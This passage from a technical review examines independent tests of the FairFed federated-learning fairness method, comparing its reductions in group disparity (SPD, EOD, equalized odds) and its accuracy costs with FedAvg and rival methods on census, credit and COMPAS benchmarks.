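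The sample is also small, with only 360 records from men. If about half of those show above-average stress, a test set with a fifth of the data would contain about 35 positives from men, and the standard error of EOD would be about 0.10. That is larger than the difference between local reweighting and FairFed. Several records can also come from the same nurse, so they provide less information than the same number of independent records would. The drop from −0.199 is large enough that some of it is probably real, but 0.004 looks more precise than the data allow.

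## Independent tests of FairFed

Four other research teams have run FairFed, each to test a method of its own. Duan and colleagues compared it with their linear program, Yu and colleagues compared it with EquFL, and *Fairis* and *FedFACT* compared it with the methods they introduce. The table covers their thirteen tasks that involve people. FairFed had a smaller disparity than FedAvg in ten of them, although two of those reductions were under 5%. It had the smallest disparity of any method in only one task.

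Each cell shows the size of the disparity on test records from the whole federation, with accuracy in percent in brackets. "Best rival" is the fairness method other than FairFed with the smallest disparity.

| Test | Metric | FedAvg | FairFed | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues: Adult, sex, 2 clients | SPD | 0.226 (84.5) | 0.030 (78.4) | Linear program 0.003 (81.0) |
| Same: health coverage, race, 50 clients | EOD | 0.062 (77.8) | 0.003 (76.4) | Linear program 0.001 (76.4) |
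| Yu and colleagues: income, sex, 51 clients | Equalized odds | 0.061 (74.9) | 0.049 (75.3) | EquFL 0.034 (70.8) |
| Same: employment, sex | Equalized odds | 0.026 (71.0) | 0.025 (60.4) | EquFL 0.021 (70.5) |
| Same: health coverage, sex | Equalized odds | 0.056 (82.4) | 0.057 (82.0) | EquFL 0.047 (81.7) |
| Same: income, race | Equalized odds | 0.340 (74.9) | 0.332 (74.8) | EquFL 0.298 |
| *Fairis*: German Credit, 5 clients | EOD | 0.098 (73.2) | 0.098 (73.2) | Fairis with record counts 0.098 (73.2) |
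| Same: Taiwan Credit | EOD | 0.161 (73.3) | 0.190 (61.2) | Fairis with record counts 0.087 (71.9) |
| Same: Adult | EOD | 0.209 (80.4) | 0.150 (81.0) | Fairis 0.184 (78.3) |
| *FedFACT*: COMPAS, 2 clients | SPD | 0.277 (69.7) | 0.101 (59.4) | FedFACT 0.013 (67.3) |
| Same: Adult, 5 clients | SPD | 0.177 (84.5) | 0.098 (80.7) | FedFACT 0.001 (82.0) |
| Same: CelebA, 5 clients | SPD | 0.144 (89.1) | 0.070 (81.9) | FedFACT 0.009 (87.3) |
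| Same: ENEM (Brazilian school exams), 5 clients | SPD | 0.216 (72.5) | 0.098 (64.9) | FedFACT 0.006 (71.2) |

### Large reductions that cost accuracy

FairFed's largest reductions in bias came with the largest losses of accuracy. On the Adult dataset, Duan and colleagues found that it cut SPD by 87% and lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points over five runs. Predicting a low income for everyone gives 76% accuracy, which FedAvg's model beat by 8.5 points and FairFed's by 2.4.

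In the *FedFACT* tests, FairFed reduced SPD by 44–64% and lost 3.8–10.3 percentage points of accuracy. The largest loss was on COMPAS, where FairFed was only 59.4% accurate. Predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been about 55% accurate. Ezzeldin and colleagues reported losses of at most about 1.5 points in their own experiments on the same two benchmarks.

The choice of metric explains part of the difference. Ezzeldin and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best EOD, whereas these two teams measured SPD on Adult. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so even a perfect model would have an SPD of about −0.20.

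But the competing methods faced the same constraint and lost less accuracy. The linear program had a smaller SPD than FairFed on Adult and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate. The versions of FedFACT that adjust decisions after training have the advantage of using each person's group, but the version that works during training does not use the group as an input. With both global and local limits, that version still had a smaller SPD and higher accuracy than FairFed on all four datasets. On Adult, its SPD was 0.001 and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 0.098 and 80.7% for FairFed.

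The results in the table come from Dirichlet splits of the sensitive attribute with a setting of 0.5. *FedFACT* also has a harder split, in which the link between group and outcome differs from client to client. This is closer to the situation that FairFed's designers had in mind, because a model's local disparity can then really differ between clients. FairFed did not do better there:

| Reduction in global SPD relative to FedAvg | Dirichlet split | Varying link between group and outcome |
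|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 64% | 27% |
| Adult | 44% | 33% |
| CelebA | 51% | 51% |
| ENEM | 55% | 49% |

Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 8.6 points in the harder split. FairFed reduced the worst-off client's SPD in all eight settings, although it is not designed to improve local fairness. On COMPAS with the Dirichlet split, the worst-off client's SPD fell from 0.359 to 0.102.

### The census tests

FairFed's strongest independent result is on public health coverage, with the 50 US states as clients. Duan and colleagues measured the difference between white and non-white people in how often the model correctly predicted that a person had coverage. FairFed reduced this global EOD from 0.062 to 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Both its EOD and its accuracy were close to those of the linear program.

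The average EOD within a state fell only slightly, from 0.103 to 0.091, with a standard deviation of 0.031. This fits a method that targets global fairness. When the linear program limited only global disparity, it reached a global EOD of 0.001, but the average EOD within states rose to 0.163. FairFed got almost the same global result without raising the average EOD within states.

Yu and colleagues also predicted health coverage, with Puerto Rico as a 51st client, and found no improvement. They compared men and women and measured equalized odds, which includes false positives that a rule based on EOD ignores. The two tests differ in too many ways for either to refute the other, but together they show that a good result for race and EOD does not carry over to sex and equalized odds, even for the same prediction task.

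FairFed's worst result in the census tests was on the employment task. Equalized odds improved by 4.8%, but the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be employed more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024. Both values are small, so the relative increase makes the harm look larger than it is. The drop in accuracy, from 71.0% to 60.4%, is more serious. No other method in that comparison lost more than 2.5 percentage points on this task.

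Yu and colleagues also ran FairFed on two image datasets, but the results are weak evidence about group fairness. The images have no demographic attribute, so the researchers treated odd-numbered and even-numbered classes as the two groups. In the handwritten-digit test, each client had images of a single digit and therefore of a single group, so the published FairFed rule would set the weights by accuracy alone. Equalized odds got 11% worse on the digits and 18% better on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

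### What the server's weights contributed

None of the four papers compares FairFed and FedAvg with the same local debiasing, but Yu and colleagues come close. In their version of FairFed, each client debiases its dataset by a method they do not name. They also ran local reweighting with FedAvg's weights. The table gives the equalized-odds disparity.

| Task | FedAvg | FedAvg, local reweighting | FairFed | FedFB |
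|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Employment, sex | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Health coverage, sex | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| Income, race | 0.340 | 0.366 | 0.332 | 0.332 |

For the three tasks with sex as the attribute, local reweighting alone was as fair as FairFed or slightly fairer, so the server's weights apparently added nothing to fairness. On the income task, however, FairFed was more accurate (75.3% against 73.9%).

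The exception is the test on income and race. As in the census study by Ezzeldin and colleagues, local reweighting widened the gap and FairFed narrowed it, but FairFed improved on FedAvg by only 2.4%, compared with about 20% in the original study. The metrics differ, since Yu and colleagues report the largest gap between any two groups for either true outcome. If their data kept several racial categories, a gap between two small groups could determine the score, and a rule that compares only two groups would not correct it.

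The clients in *Fairis* trained identical four-layer networks with a loss that gave both outcomes equal importance. They applied no local debiasing, which FairFed's designers consider necessary, so the tests show the effect of FairFed's aggregation weights alone. The weights improved the result on Adult, made no difference on German Credit and worsened the result on Taiwan Credit.

The Adult test by Duan and colleagues has a different problem. FairFed had a large effect, but its weights can hardly explain it. One client held the people with a doctorate, about 1.3% of Adult, and the other held everyone else, so FedAvg already gives the larger client almost 99% of the weight. The global SPD is then nearly the same as the larger client's own SPD, so that client's gap is close to zero.

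With two clients, the average gap is halfway between their gaps. At β = 1, which this test used, the doctorate client would lose its entire weight of 0.013 in one round if its gap were 0.026 larger than the large client's. The large client's weight would then rise from 0.987 to 1. Such a small change could not plausibly reduce SPD from 0.226 to 0.030.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The clients may also have debiased their data, although the paper's description of the FairFed baseline mentions only the aggregation weights. Or the implementation may have allowed negative weights. If the doctorate client's gap were 0.10 larger in every round, its weight would fall by 0.05 a round and reach about −0.74 after 15 rounds, about as many as FairFed needed. The large client's weight would then be 1.74, and the average would lie well outside the range of the two clients' copies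 of the model, which could also explain the loss of accuracy. In either case, the result is weak evidence for the aggregation rule.

### One model against several

Yu and colleagues report four fairness metrics for every method. They trained EquFL separately for each metric, but they treated FairFed as a general-purpose method and judged one model on all four. In the income task with sex as the attribute, a comparison of single models looks different:

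| Income, sex | Equalized odds | Statistical parity | Calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.061 | 0.093 | 0.034 | 74.9% |
| FairFed, one model | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 75.3% |
| EquFL, trained for equalized odds | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 70.8% |
| EquFL, a separate model for each metric | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 70.4% to 71.2% |

EquFL still does better than FairFed on equalized odds and statistical parity. But the EquFL version trained for equalized odds had worse calibration than FedAvg, while FairFed had better calibration than FedAvg and was 4.6 points more accurate than EquFL. A bank choosing between them would face a closer decision than the main results suggest.

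The same experiments included a baseline in which the server added a random number between −2 and 2 to every parameter's update. This noise reduced the equalized-odds disparity by 27% on income and sex, compared with 20% for FairFed, and by 6% on income and race, compared with 2% for FairFed. Noise can make a model look fairer by making it less accurate, and in the first case accuracy fell to 72.2%, while FairFed's rose. Noise also did not help consistently, since random numbers from a normal distribution made equalized odds worse on all four census tasks. Still, if random changes can reduce disparity by 27%, a 20% reduction is not strong evidence that a fairness method works.

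### The fairness budget and the number of clients

*Fairis* and Duan and colleagues both used β = 1, as Ezzeldin and colleagues did in their main results. Setting β to 1 has a much stronger effect in a large federation, where each client starts with little weight. Yu and colleagues do not state their value.

In the health-coverage test with 50 states, the average EOD within a state was 0.103 under FedAvg and the global EOD was 0.062. The gaps between the local and global values for that model must therefore average at least 0.04, twice the average state's starting weight of 0.02. A state of average size with a gap 0.02 above the average gap would lose all its weight in the first round, so FairFed may have trained mainly on a subset of the states. Accuracy held up, perhaps because the remaining states were similar enough to the rest.

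The same mechanism could explain the collapse in accuracy on the employment task, where Yu and colleagues trained for 100 rounds with 51 clients. FairFed's corrections had far more rounds to accumulate than in the original benchmark tests, which ran for 10 to 20 rounds. Local reweighting under FedAvg kept an accuracy of 70.1% on this task, which suggests that the aggregation weights caused the collapse, although the unnamed debiasing method may also have contributed. Confirming the cause would require the weights from each round.

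*Fairis* may also have tested a noticeably different rule, because its global value is an average of absolute EODs. The difference matters most when clients are biased in opposite directions. Suppose three banks have equal numbers of records and of positives from each group, and their EODs are −0.10, −0.10 and +0.10. The true global EOD is −0.033. Under the published rule, the gaps are 0.067, 0.067 and 0.133, and with β = 1 the weights become 0.356, 0.356 and 0.289. Under the *Fairis* version, all three scores and the global value are 0.10, so every gap is zero and the weights do not change, even though one bank favors the opposite group.

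### How much chance could explain

*Fairis* shows the uncertainty most clearly. The researchers divided each dataset by both group and outcome, trained for 16 rounds with three random seeds, and tested every client's model on the same 20% of the records. They excluded models that gave everyone the same prediction, because these would count as fair despite being useless.

On Adult, the average EOD was 0.150 for FairFed (standard deviation 0.119) and 0.209 for FedAvg (standard deviation 0.252). Models from the same run share most of their training, so there are closer to three independent results than fifteen. The standard error of FedAvg's average could then be as large as 0.15, more than twice the 0.059 difference between the methods. The increase in EOD on Taiwan Credit, from 0.161 to 0.190, is also well within the noise.

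FairFed's loss of accuracy on Taiwan Credit is harder to dismiss. About 22% of the customers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right 78% of the time. Every method scored below that because the loss function gave both outcomes equal weight. But FairFed's accuracy was 12 points below FedAvg's, and its EOD was no better.

In a second set of tests, ten clients shared only the two network layers nearest the input. FairFed had the smallest EOD of any method on two of the three datasets, reducing it from 0.209 to 0.173 on Adult and from 0.426 to 0.382 on Taiwan Credit. Fairis did worse than FedAvg on both, at 0.251 and 0.467. The standard deviations were again around 0.2, and the paper concludes that no method is best when all clients are honest. Still, these are the most favorable comparisons for FairFed outside its own paper, and the researchers who ran them were arguing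 against it.

### Comparisons between older methods

Researchers have little incentive to tune rival methods as carefully as their own. Duan and colleagues reported a global SPD of 0.003 for the linear program on Adult with two clients, while *FedFACT* reported 0.026 with five. Accuracy was about 81% in both tests. The gap in SPD may come from the different clients or from the amount of tuning.

This problem is less likely to affect comparisons between two methods that the researchers did not invent. Two of the papers include both FairFed and FedFB, which weights groups instead of clients. FedFB had a smaller equalized-odds disparity on three of the four census tasks and was level with FairFed on the fourth. In the *FedFACT* tests, FedFB had a smaller global SPD in six of eight settings. In the other two, both on CelebA, FairFed had a lower SPD (0.070 against 0.119 in the Dirichlet split)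 but also lower accuracy (81.9% against 85.3%). This later evidence favors FedFB, whereas Ezzeldin and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on Adult and FairFed ahead on COMPAS when its clients used FairBatch.

FairFed did better against the other older methods. Duan and colleagues compared it with Fair-FATE, the local-fairness method FCFL, and EquiFL, which adds a fairness penalty to each client's loss (and is unrelated to EquFL). FairFed had the smallest global disparity of the four on both datasets. On health coverage, its EOD was 0.003, compared with 0.032 for FCFL, 0.042 for EquiFL and 0.049 for Fair-FATE. It was also the fastest of the four, taking 28 seconds on Adult and 485 on health coverage. The linear program, which starts from an ordinary FedAvg model, took 19 and 228 seconds.

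All of these tests use public benchmark data, and none of the four papers tests FairFed on patient records. Duan and colleagues used one medical dataset, the photographs of skin lesions, but left FairFed and the other older methods out of that test. Those methods handle yes-or-no outcomes, and most cannot be extended to equalized odds with four diagnoses.
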